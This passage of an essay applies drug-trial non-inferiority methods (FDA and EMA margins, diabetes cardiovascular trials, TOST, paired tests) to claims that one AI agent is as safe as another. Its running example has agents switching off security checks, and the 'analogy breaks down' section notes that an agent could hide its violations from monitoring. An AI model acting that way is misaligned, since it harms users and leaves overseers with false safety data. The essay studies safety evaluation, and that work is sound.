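Drug trials often have to do without a placebo group, but an AI developer can usually run an unprotected model in an isolated test environment. If it includes that model in the same evaluation, as in a three-arm drug trial, it doesn't need the constancy assumption. A developer that reuses last year's measurement does need it. If attackers have since found a technique that raises A's rate from 4% to 9%, while the unprotected model stays at 12%, the safeguards now lower the rate by only 3 pp. A margin of 2.8 pp would allow a candidate to lose nearly all of that reduction.

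M1 also depends on what "without safeguards" means. The developer might remove the filters, undo the safety training or train a version that complies with every request. A developer who wanted a wide margin could pick the least safe version for comparison.

A and B also lack a common baseline. In a randomised drug trial, the two groups of patients would have done equally well on placebo, apart from chance. But A and B may behave very differently without their safeguards. B might stay within the margin because it is too weak to find the shortcut, even if its safeguards do nothing.

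The most serious problem is that a fraction of a gain is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the unprotected model takes the shortcut on 40% of tasks instead of 12%. M1 is then about 33 pp, and preserving half of it would allow B's violation rate to rise from 4% to about 20%. The margin is much wider only because the unprotected model is more dangerous. The European Medicines Agency makes the same point about drugs. An established treatment's large effect does not make it acceptable for patients to lose a large part of that effect.

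### Justifying a safety margin in terms of harm

For safety comparisons, the European agency's draft guidance is that the margin should have a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk. (The draft came out in November 2025 and was open for comment until 31 May 2026.) The FDA's limits of 1.8 and 1.3 on the risk ratio for heart problems with new diabetes drugs are margins of this kind.

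For an AI agent, the developer can start by converting the margin into a number of harmful actions:

extra harmful actions = number of tasks × share of tasks that offer the shortcut × margin

A margin of 2 pp allows up to 20,000 extra violations per million tasks if every task offers the shortcut. Real work would offer it far less often than a benchmark designed to include it. If one task in 1,000 offers the shortcut, the same margin allows up to 20 extra violations per million.

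A better way to set the margin is to start from the harm. Suppose an operator runs 50 million tasks a month and one in 1,000 offers the shortcut, giving 50,000 opportunities. If its security team can find and repair at most 100 extra incidents a month, the margin should be 100/50,000, or 0.2 percentage points. A margin of 2 percentage points would allow up to 1,000 extra incidents a month.

The main weakness of this calculation is that the operator may know only roughly what share of tasks offer the shortcut. If that estimate is ten times too low, the predicted number of incidents is too. The agent may also behave differently on real tasks than on the benchmark. But a critic can replace any of these factors with a better estimate, which they couldn't do if the margin were given as "2 percentage points" with no explanation.

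A count also treats all violations alike, although switching off a security check in a draft is much less serious than switching one off in a hospital's live system. The FDA expects a stricter M2 when a treatment failure is irreversible. An evaluator could similarly set a much smaller margin for damage the operator can't undo than for damage it can.

Margins based on harm will often be too small to test with an affordable evaluation. With 1,000 tasks per agent, the interval in the running example extends 1.8 pp on either side of the estimate, so B could not pass with a margin of 0.2 pp even if the two agents had identical scores. The European draft warns against defining an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a difference that matters. The sponsor should instead acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate the claim to the expected standard. The warning concerns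 efficacy, but the reasoning applies equally to safety.

The FDA gives more weight to feasibility. It usually sets M2 at half of M1 in trials of heart drugs, partly because preserving more of the effect would require impractically large trials. This compromise is easier to accept for effectiveness than for safety, because a drug that preserves half of a proven benefit still helps patients. An increase in harmful actions has no such benefit, so the effort of running a larger evaluation is a poor reason to tolerate it.

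The two agencies also disagree about whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow one for a drug with fewer serious side effects or some other important advantage. The European agency does not let sponsors use assumed advantages to widen the margin at the planning stage. It prefers them to demonstrate the advantages in the trial, and it weighs benefits against losses afterwards. The European approach seems better for AI safety. The people harmed by a few more violations may not be the ones who benefit from B's greater ability, so a developer may be wrong to assume that the ability makes up for the violations. If B is more useful, operators will probably also give it more tasks, which raises the number of violations even if the rate stays the same.

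### Absolute and ratio margins

At A's violation rate of 4%, a margin of 2 pp tolerates half again as many violations, which is the same limit as a ratio of 1.5. At any other rate, the two margins diverge:

| A's violation rate | B's limit with a margin of +2 pp | B's limit with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% (21 times A's rate) | 0.15% |
| 1% | 3% (3 times) | 1.5% |
| 4% | 6% (1.5 times) | 6% |
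| 20% | 22% (1.1 times) | 30% |

An absolute margin allows a very large relative increase in violations when they are rare, as they should be for the most serious harms, while a ratio margin allows a large absolute increase when they are common.

The FDA has used both absolute margins and ratios. Antibiotic trials commonly use absolute margins of 10 to 15 percentage points. In trials of heart drugs, the FDA has found that ratios tend to be more stable than absolute differences when the underlying risk changes. Mortality in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials was falling over time, so even if streptokinase kept preventing the same proportion of deaths, it would save fewer patients per 100, and the M1 of 2.1 points would become too large. For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA switched to ratios. Tenecteplase was compared with an established drug that reduced the risk of death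 to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. A drug that preserved half of that reduction would have a ratio of 0.89 to placebo, so the margin for comparing the two drugs directly was 0.89/0.78, or 1.14. The upper limit for that ratio in the trial was 1.104, which was below the margin, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

The blood thinner ximelagatran failed its non-inferiority test against warfarin. Six trials had shown that warfarin reduced the risk of stroke and related events to 0.36 times the risk on placebo, with an upper confidence limit of 0.527. Losing an effect of 0.527 would multiply the risk by 1/0.527, so M1 was about 1.90. Halving an effect on a ratio scale means taking the square root, so M2 was about 1.38. The confidence interval for ximelagatran relative to warfarin was 0.91 to 2.12, and its upper limit exceeded even M1.

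Ratios are also harder to dilute than differences in AI evaluations. In the earlier example, adding tasks with no shortcut brought the gap inside the 2 pp margin, but the ratio of B's rate to A's stayed at 1.625. Recording random crashes as safe also leaves the ratio unchanged if the crashes affect both agents equally.

A margin expressed as a ratio must compare violation rates. If the violation rate rises from 4% to 6%, it has grown by 50%, but the share of tasks completed without a violation has fallen from 96% to 94%, a relative loss of only about 2%.

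An evaluator who cares about both rare and common harms can set both margins and require B to pass each test. The absolute margin limits the number of extra incidents, and the ratio margin limits the relative increase when incidents are rare. In the running example, B fails both tests. The observed ratio is 1.15, with a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 1.74, so the data don't rule out a rise of more than 50%.

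### Reporting a bound instead of a margin

Even with these methods, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and reasonable people will disagree. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies similarly objected that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and that the final version offered no new definition.

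Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, conclude that researchers should stop treating equivalence as a test with a fixed margin. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support at a chosen confidence level. For agents A and B, with 95% confidence, this is

0.6 + 1.645 × 0.91 ≈ 2.1 pp.

The evaluator would report that B is less than 2.1 percentage points worse than A, and readers could compare that with their own limits. The data would show that B is acceptable to a reader who can tolerate 3 points, but would be insufficient for one who can tolerate only 1 point.

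Koobs and Koning argue that such a bound is more useful for decisions. The operator with 50,000 opportunities a month can work out that switching to B would add fewer than about 1,050 incidents a month, at the same level of confidence. The guarantee holds whatever the operator decides after seeing the bound, provided the loss never shrinks as the true difference grows. A pass at a fixed margin is the right result to report only if the loss depends solely on which side of the margin the true difference is on. This might happen if a contract imposed a flat penalty for a model that was worse by 2 pp or more, but most harm increases gradually.

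The confidence level still has to be fixed in advance. The same data give a bound of 2.1 pp at 95% confidence, 1.8 pp at 90% and 1.4 pp at 80%. A developer who wants to advertise "less than 2 pp" could look at all three and report the 90% bound, but the stated 90% would no longer be accurate because the choice depended on the data.

Koobs and Koning solve this problem with e-values. An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis. Its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so large values are unlikely in that case. For every possible margin, the evaluator calculates an e-value against the hypothesis that B is worse by that much or more. The 95% confidence bound is the smallest margin with an e-value of at least 20, and the 90% bound is the smallest with an e-value of at least 10. The developer may look at all the bounds before choosing one. The error guarantee holds on average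 over such choices, though the bound at any one level will generally be looser than one designed for that level alone.

Two earlier objections concern whether such a bound can support a claim of equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson pointed out that the data reject the hypothesis at the reported bound by construction, so the procedure cannot fail. Ng argued that an identical repeat of the study would reject that hypothesis only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound should be judged by how useful it is for later decisions, and that it has its own formal guarantee. This answers the objections to the bound itself, but not to calling the result parity. Any evaluation yields some bound, and a very small evaluation might show only that B is less than 15 pp worse than A. To say that B is "as safe as" A, somebody must still decide whether that is close enough.

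The European Medicines Agency says that conclusions about equivalence should typically rest on the margin fixed in advance, not on the observed interval. Using the edge of the interval amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails. This can raise the rate of false conclusions when a trial has further outcomes in its formal testing plan. An AI evaluation would have the same problem if it tested sabotage first and went on to data theft only if the agent passed, because the agent always passes the first test when the margin moves to fit the data. The agency does allow several margins if the plan specifies them and controls the error rate.

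Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, shows how well a data-dependent bound can work with a lot of data. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight open-weight models, asked them whether anything had changed, and scored how well their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the models scored 50.07%. Ferrara then inverted TOST to find the smallest margin at which it would pass, rather than choosing a margin. That smallest margin was 0.15 percentage points.

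With a bound that tight, the choice of margin is almost irrelevant, because few people would care if a model detected alterations 0.15 points better than guessing. In the running example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a difference of 2.1 pp matters. Ferrara's bound applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence separated real from sham alterations with a score of 64.7%.

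The best practice for a safety claim is to fix a margin in advance, explain it in terms of harm, and report the confidence bound so that readers who reject the margin can still use the result.

### Margins chosen after the results

An equivalence result is much weaker evidence if someone chose the margin after seeing the data, even if everyone involved is honest. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) changed how often models made unsafe tool calls by adding a vector to their internal activations. They estimated the vector from the responses of either the original model or a compressed copy, and wanted to know whether the two resulting vectors had the same effect. They found no significant difference in their planned difference tests, and correctly did not treat this as equivalence.

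A reviewer then suggested a margin of ±7 percentage points. Bonás and colleagues tested five comparisons against it, and all five 98% intervals fell inside. They say the margin was "neither prespecified nor independently established as practically negligible" and call the analysis exploratory. One of the stricter intervals in their original analysis runs from −7.01 to +3.15 percentage points, so it would have fallen just outside this margin. There is no sign that the reviewer chose 7 to fit the results, but readers cannot rule that out. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages margins defined after the fact for this reason.

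Calculating M1 would have exposed another problem with the margin of 7 pp. The vectors raised the rate of unsafe calls by 77 to 78 pp in Qwen3.5-9B, so a difference of 7 pp is comparatively small. In Ministral-3-8B, they shifted the rate by only 6 to 7 pp in either direction, so a vector that did nothing would be within 7 pp of either version. The Ministral data support tighter bounds than ±7 pp. The original intervals for the difference between the two versions run from −4.6 to +0.5 pp when the vectors raise the rate and from −1.4 to +1.7 pp when they lower it. Reporting these intervals is more informative than reporting a pass at ±7 pp, and it doesn't require justifying a margin.

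## How drug regulators ruled out added harm: diabetes medicines

In December 2008, the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the drugs did not add too much risk of heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease. This is the closest regulatory precedent for testing a claim that one AI model is as safe as another, because companies had to measure a harm and rule out any increase above a published limit.

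### The rosiglitazone dispute

The FDA approves drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lower blood sugar. Lower blood sugar helps protect the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but the FDA does not accept it as evidence that a drug prevents heart attacks or strokes. Heart disease and stroke cause most deaths among people with diabetes, so the FDA could approve a drug that makes these deaths more likely.

A background document from the FDA (2018) describes several signs that this was happening. In a trial reported in 1970, patients who took tolbutamide died of cardiovascular disease about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. In pooled trials of muraglitazar, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% of the others, and the FDA never approved it. In 2007, a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 42 earlier trials linked rosiglitazone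 (Avandia), which was already in wide use, to 43% more heart attacks and 64% more cardiovascular deaths.

The rosiglitazone trials recorded so few heart problems that they were a poor basis for settling the question. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025) describes a larger set of 54 trials. In 15 of them, no patient had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21, only one treatment group had any. Two thirds of the trials therefore could not provide an ordinary risk ratio by themselves.

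In July 2008, most members of an FDA advisory committee thought it reasonable to require an upper limit of 1.2 to 1.4 on the ratio of the risk with a new drug to the risk without it. The FDA chose a looser limit for approval and a stricter one to be met afterwards.

### Two limits, before and after approval

Under the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to count cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients on the new drug and in a control group. The consequences depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio:

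| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 1.8 | The company needs more data before applying for approval, if necessary from a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug but will generally require a further trial to get below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

The FDA also warned that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8. The lower end would then be about 1.25, so the data would show a real increase in risk.

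These ratios allow substantial harm. If 3% of patients have an event each year without the drug, a ratio of 1.3 means 0.9 extra events per 100 patients a year, and a ratio of 1.8 means 2.4.

The guidance also changed how companies collected the data. Before 2008, the doctors running a trial used their own judgement to report heart problems, and practice varied between hospitals. The FDA wanted an independent committee to decide which cases counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. It also asked companies to enrol older patients and those with advanced disease or damaged kidneys, who have more heart problems and are among the people who will take the drug if it is approved. It wanted trials to last longer than the usual three to six months, for example at least two years.

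European regulators updated their own guideline in 2012. *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015) describes it as similar but without numerical limits.

### Counting events instead of patients

A company planning such a trial needs to know how many events it must observe. Suppose the two groups are the same size, the drug has no effect on risk, and the trial records *D* events in total, about *D*/2 in each group. When events are fairly rare, the logarithm of a count *n* has a variance of about 1/*n*. The variance of the log risk ratio is therefore about 2/*D* + 2/*D* = 4/*D*, and its standard error is 2/√*D*.

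To pass at a limit *M*, the observed log ratio plus 1.96 standard errors must be below ln *M*. If the true ratio is 1, the observed log ratio will be less than 1.28 standard errors above zero 90% of the time. For a power of 90%, the company therefore needs

(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√*D* = ln *M*, or *D* = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *M*)².

This gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. An FDA presentation, Yanoff's *History of the 2008 Cardiovascular Guidance* (2018), lists the same numbers, along with the largest observed ratio that would still pass:

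| Limit | Events needed | Largest passing estimate | Patient-years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 1.32 | 2,933 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

The formula does not include the number of patients, because patients who stay well add very little information about the ratio. A trial with 30,000 patients and 300 events is about as informative as one with 3,000 patients and 300 events. Before 2008, the main trials of alogliptin had 4,702 patients but only 18 cardiovascular events. Even with equal groups and no observed difference, 18 events would give a 95% interval for the ratio from about 0.4 to 2.5.

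Most of the big diabetes trials were therefore event-driven, meaning they continued until they had recorded a planned number of events. If patients have fewer events than expected, such a trial takes longer but keeps its statistical power.

The calculation assumes that the drug has no effect on risk. If the drug raises the risk by 10%, a trial with 611 events has only about a 54% chance of passing at 1.3. If the drug lowers the risk, far fewer events are enough. *6 choose 4* (Yung, Rufibach and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to deaths in a lymphoma trial. If the treatment cuts the death rate by 20%, 178 deaths give a 90% chance of ruling out a 30% increase. A company that overestimates the benefit is more likely to fail the test, but a treatment that raises the death rate by 30% still has only a 2.5% chance of passing.

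Yung and colleagues also compare the FDA's 2008 staged margin with a constant one. Under the FDA's approach, the error rate stays the same and the limit tightens from 1.59 after 89 deaths to 1.30 after 178. A company could instead keep the limit at 1.30 throughout and accept a higher error rate early on. After 89 deaths, a treatment that raises the death rate by 30% would then have a 15.7% chance of passing. The same observed results pass under both approaches, so making a decision on early data means accepting either a wide margin or a high error rate.

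### What the trials found

By October 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the guidance, and the FDA concluded that none showed an increased risk of its main cardiovascular outcome. Three of these trials, which each compared a drug with a placebo on top of patients' usual care, show the limits of that conclusion.

| Trial and drug | Patients | Main events | Ratio for main outcome | Ratio for another harm |
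|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53, saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | Heart failure admissions: 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) |
| EXAMINE, alogliptin | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16) | Heart failure admissions: 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58) |
| SUSTAIN-6, semaglutide | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) | Eye damage (retinopathy): 1.76 (1.11 to 2.78) |

SAVOR-TIMI 53, which Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues (2013) reported in *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, followed patients for a median of 2.1 years, most of whom already had cardiovascular disease. The main outcome, which combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, occurred in 613 patients on saxagliptin and 609 on placebo, which is strong evidence of parity. But 289 patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. If the FDA had applied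 its limit of 1.3 to heart failure, the drug would have failed, because the confidence interval for the hazard ratio extended to 1.51.

The investigators found the problem because they had set out to measure heart failure. *Heart failure, saxagliptin, and diabetes mellitus* (2014) reports that hospital admission for heart failure was a planned part of the trial's secondary outcome, and that few earlier diabetes trials had assessed heart failure in this way. Similarly, a developer who shows that an agent switches off security checks no more often than its predecessor may have missed an increase in data leaks if the tests did not measure leaks.

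EXAMINE enrolled patients who had recently had a heart attack or severe angina, and its results were used for both stages of the guidance. An interim analysis with 83 events gave a ratio of 0.81, with an upper limit of 1.5 at a 99.5% confidence level, which was enough for the stage before approval. The final analysis then ruled out a ratio of 1.3 or higher. The increase in heart failure was not statistically significant, but it was similar in size to the one in SAVOR-TIMI 53, and the FDA noted that a longer trial might have confirmed it. The lack of significance does not show that the drug had no effect on heart failure, though results of difference tests are easily misread that way.

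The company that makes semaglutide ran SUSTAIN-6 before approval to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.8 for cardiovascular events. It planned for at least 122 events and at least two years of follow-up, and recorded 254 events. The drug reduced cardiovascular events, but eye damage was more common, with 50 cases on semaglutide and 29 on placebo.

Even the main outcome could hide a difference, because it combined several kinds of harm. *Review of Design and Results of Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (Condarco and Niyyati, 2018) reports that empagliflozin reduced the combined outcome to 0.86 times the rate on placebo, and cardiovascular deaths to 0.62 times. But the ratio for non-fatal stroke was 1.24, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.67, so the trial could not rule out a substantial increase in strokes.

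### Dropping the uniform limit

The FDA brought the guidance back to its advisory committee in October 2018 and asked whether every new diabetes drug should have to rule out an unacceptable increase in risk, even if earlier trials had shown no sign of a problem. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record a vote of 10 to 9 in favour. The members agreed that the guidance had benefited patients and doctors, and some who voted no objected mainly to the wording of the question.

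Most of the committee wanted to replace the two-step system. Many members supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5, which would require 256 events. Members disagreed about whether an independent committee needed to judge the events, but all agreed that trials should include higher-risk patients. Cost was another reason for change, as AJMC reported in *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018).

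In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and issued a draft replacement with no uniform limit. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) gives two main reasons. None of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events, and the committee had advised the FDA to base requirements after approval on warning signs for the particular drug. The draft instead asks for a minimum amount of exposure before approval:

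- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in the main trials
- at least 1,500 patients on it for one year and 500 for two years
- at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have cardiovascular or chronic kidney disease.

The draft keeps adjudication of cardiovascular events. If a specific concern arises before approval, the FDA may still ask a company to collect enough events to rule out a meaningful risk.

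The draft's 4,000 patient-years are close to the 4,067 that the old calculation required for a limit of 1.8, but they provide much less assurance. The old calculation assumed that 3% of patients would have an event each year. If 1% do, 4,000 patient-years will produce only about 40 events. The draft also does not specify how large an increase in risk the data must rule out.

The FDA's case for the change is reasonable for drugs similar to those already tested but weaker for a drug that works in a new way, because the eight completed trials covered only three drug classes. The large trials also found harms that the smaller ones had missed, including heart failure with saxagliptin and amputations with canagliflozin. In the 2020 draft, the FDA partly addresses this by asking for a wider range of patients, but detecting rare harms still requires large numbers of events.

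In May 2026, the FDA's web page for the document still marked it as a draft. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the new and revised drafts that its drug centre plans to publish in 2026, does not include a new version.

### Applying the approach to AI agents

A developer could apply one margin before releasing a model and a stricter one afterward. In the running example, the ratio of agent B's violation rate to agent A's has a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 1.74. B would pass a limit of 1.8 before release, and the developer would then have to collect enough data from real use to show that the ratio is below 1.3. Real use involves far more tasks than any benchmark, so it could provide data on violations that would be too expensive to produce in testing.

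This plan's weakness is that the public bears the extra risk during the second stage. Diabetes patients who accept some uncertainty about a new drug also get its benefits, but an agent may leak the data of someone who has never used it. A looser first limit is defensible only for harms that the operator can detect and repair. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model, so staging cannot work for models whose weights anyone can download.

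Independent adjudication is easier to carry over to AI tests. Reviewers from outside the developer can read the record of each suspected violation, with the model's name removed, and decide whether it counts. This matters even if errors in the initial grading affect both agents equally. Suppose the true violation rates are 4% and 6.5%, a ratio of about 1.6, and an automatic grader also flags 4% of harmless runs. The measured rates become about 7.8% and 10.2%, and the ratio falls to 1.3. Careful review of the flagged runs would restore the true ratio. Reviewers should also check a sample of the runs that the grader passed, in case it missed violations.

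Using harder test tasks is like enrolling higher-risk patients. At a violation rate of 4%, two equally safe agents need about 3,050 runs in total to produce 122 violations. On harder tasks that raise the rate to 20%, they need only 610. But the advisory committee worried that results from high-risk patients might not apply to everyone else, and results from hard tasks might not apply to ordinary ones. Two agents may be equally bad at resisting strong temptation while one of them is much worse on ordinary work, so the developer needs to include some ordinary tasks as well.

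### Where the analogy breaks down

Saxagliptin did not change during its trial, but a developer may replace agent B within months, before the second stage has collected enough violations. Adding up violations across versions would solve the problem only if the versions were equally safe, which is what needs to be tested. In 2018, the committee similarly discussed whether a safety result for one drug should count for others in its class. Most members thought that each drug needed its own assessment, because nobody knew how the drugs produced their cardiovascular effects.

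Unlike heart disease, attackers also adapt, so a ratio measured before release can become outdated as soon as someone finds a technique that works only on B. Attacks can also break the event formula's assumption that events are largely independent. If 100 violations all come from one trick that users copied from a website, the formula counts them as 100 separate pieces of evidence, although they reveal little more than a single weakness.

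The drug trials assigned patients to treatments at random, so the groups differed only by chance at the start. Users of AI models choose which model to use, so if cautious companies switch to B first, B may have fewer violations because of its users rather than because it is safer. Before release, the developer can avoid this problem by giving both agents the same tasks. After release, an operator could send each request to A or B at random, but would have to keep the old model running, and an attacker could resubmit a request until it reached the weaker agent.

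The operator would also miss some of the harm. Investigators in a drug trial follow the patients in both groups and look for heart attacks, but an operator counts only the violations that its monitoring detects. If B is better than A at hiding violations, B could have a lower recorded violation rate than A but a higher true rate.

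## Carrying out the test

Once the evaluator has fixed the claim, the reference model and the margin, the test takes a few lines of arithmetic. The result can still depend on how the evaluator calculates the standard error, as it does in the running example.

### The non-inferiority test

As before, *d* is the true difference (B's violation rate minus A's) and *M* is the margin. The test has four steps:

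1. Assume as the null hypothesis that B is worse by the margin or more (*d* ≥ *M*).
2. Calculate the observed difference and its standard error.
3. Calculate *z* = (observed difference − *M*) / standard error.
4. Reject the null hypothesis, and conclude that B is non-inferior, if *z* is below −1.96.

With this cut-off, a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing, and an even worse candidate has a smaller chance.

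In the running example, with the two sets of runs treated as independent and a margin *M* of 2 percentage points, *z* is (0.6 − 2.0)/0.91 = −1.54. The p-value is 0.061, so B does not pass. The 95% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, because its upper end, the observed difference plus 1.96 standard errors, is below *M* exactly when *z* is below −1.96. Here the upper end is 2.4 percentage points, which is above the margin.

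### Two one-sided tests

To claim equivalence, the evaluator also has to rule out that B is much safer than A. TOST, which Schuirmann compared with the older power approach in 1987, adds a second test with the null hypothesis *d* ≤ −*M*. Its statistic is (observed difference + *M*) / standard error, which must exceed the positive cut-off. In the running example it is 2.6/0.91 = 2.87, with a p-value of 0.002. The evaluator can therefore rule out that B is safer by 2 pp or more, but not that it is less safe by 2 pp or more, so they have not shown equivalence.

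Both tests must reject their null hypotheses, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two (*TOST Equivalence Test*, SAS statistics software manual). Here it is 0.061.

Software labels can lead an evaluator to read the wrong result. In the output shown in *Equivalence Tests*, the guide to the marginaleffects package for R and Python, the "non-inferiority" column tests whether a value is above the lower bound, which is the right test when higher scores are better. For violation rates, lower is better, so the safety claim depends on the upper bound, which the package labels "non-superiority". In the running example, an evaluator who read the wrong column would report p = 0.002 instead of 0.061 and would declare B non-inferior based on evidence that it isn't much safer.

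Running two tests normally raises the chance of a false positive, because either one might succeed by luck. TOST avoids this by requiring both tests to reject. Suppose B is truly worse by 2 pp and the chosen error rate is 5%. The test against "worse by 2 pp or more" then has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting, and requiring the other test to reject as well can't make a false pass more likely. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves this in one line from the fact that the probability of two events both happening is never greater than the probability of either one. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle, and *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies it by reporting only the larger p-value.

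### 90% or 95% intervals

Many papers run each of the two tests at 5%. This matches a 90% interval, which leaves 5% beyond each end. Singh uses this convention, and so does the standard rule for generic drugs. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%, because the true difference cannot be above +*M* and below −*M* at once, so only one of the two 5% risks applies.

The European Medicines Agency draft instead specifies a 95% interval, with 2.5% on each side, for both non-inferiority and equivalence. This matches the usual two-sided difference test at 5%, so one interval can be used for every comparison in a trial.

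The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval can change the result in close cases. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small audio model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of ±0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models passed as equivalent. The 95% interval would have extended to about 0.251, just outside the margin.

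For safety claims, 2.5% on each side is a better default than 5%. A candidate that is worse by exactly the margin then passes one time in 40 instead of one time in 20, and the people harmed by a wrong pass usually had no say in the choice. The stricter rule needs roughly a quarter more tasks. The evaluator has to state the chosen level in the plan.

### When both agents face the same tasks

So far the calculation has ignored the fact that A and B attempted the same 1,000 tasks. Their results on each task were:

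| | B violates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A violates** | 25 | 15 |
| **A does not** | 21 | 939 |

The agents got the same outcome on 964 tasks, which contribute nothing to the difference between them. The observed difference comes entirely from the other 36: (21 − 15)/1,000 = 0.6 pp. The share of tasks on which the outcomes differ, here 3.6%, is the discordance. The standard error for paired data depends on it:

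√((discordance − difference²) / number of tasks) = √((0.036 − 0.006²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0060, or 0.60 pp.

The paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired 0.91 pp because some tasks tend to elicit violations from both agents. If the evaluator happens to draw many such tasks, both violation rates rise and the difference between them barely changes. The unpaired formula assumes the two rates vary independently.

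| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval (pp) | 2 pp margin | 1 pp margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.91 pp | −1.2 to +2.4 | missed (p = 0.061) | missed (p = 0.33) |
| Paired | 0.60 pp | −0.6 to +1.8 | met (p = 0.010) | missed (p = 0.25) |

The same runs now show that B is non-inferior within 2 pp. They also show equivalence within 2 pp, since the lower end is well above −2.

This gain is typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score alone. In the running example, A's score has a standard error of 0.62 pp. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 pp to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 pp in a paired one.

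Pairing helps more when the models are very similar. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 50% accuracy and a compressed copy that gets a different outcome on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that pairing can increase the variance if each model tends to fail where the other succeeds, though models usually struggle with the same questions.

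Pairing requires the evaluator to record which task each result came from. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the researchers kept the outcomes on 5,000 problem instances but did not link them across the conditions being compared, so their equivalence test had to use the averages of three runs per condition. Pairs can also be incomplete, for example when B's run crashes and A's does not. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* deals with this problem in a trial where each stroke patient was assessed both by a neurologist on the ward and by one using telemedicine. The formula above needs both results from each pair. It also assumes that the tasks are independent, so related tasks require a further correction.

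### McNemar's test is still a difference test

McNemar's test, from 1947, is the best-known test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. It uses only the tasks on which the outcomes differ. If A and B have the same true violation rate, "only B" and "only A" should be equally common among these tasks. The statistic is (21 − 15)² / (21 + 15) = 1, which gives a p-value of 0.32.

Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version for detecting whether compression has made a model worse. It treats each discordant task as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. The method was sensitive enough in one comparison to show that an accuracy drop of 0.79 percentage points in a version of Llama 3.1 8B was very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.00002). But it tests for a difference, so a large p-value does not show that the models perform equally well.

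*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used difference and equivalence tests to compare models' accuracy on matched puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test found a difference for four of 12 models, while a paired TOST found all 12 equivalent within ±10 pp. The largest of the four differences was 4.8 pp. A difference of that size may be negligible for a puzzle benchmark, but a safety evaluator with the same results would have to explain why a 10 pp difference was tolerable.

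Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions on which two models are unlikely to differ, since such questions cost money and add almost nothing to the power to detect a change. For a parity claim, those questions still belong in the denominator. If the evaluator in the running example kept only the 36 discordant tasks, the difference would be 6/36, or 17 pp, which could not be compared with a 2 pp margin chosen for the full set of tasks.

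### What the running example supports

The ratio of violation rates gives a less comfortable picture than the difference. For paired data, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√((15 + 21) / (40 × 46)) ≈ 0.14.

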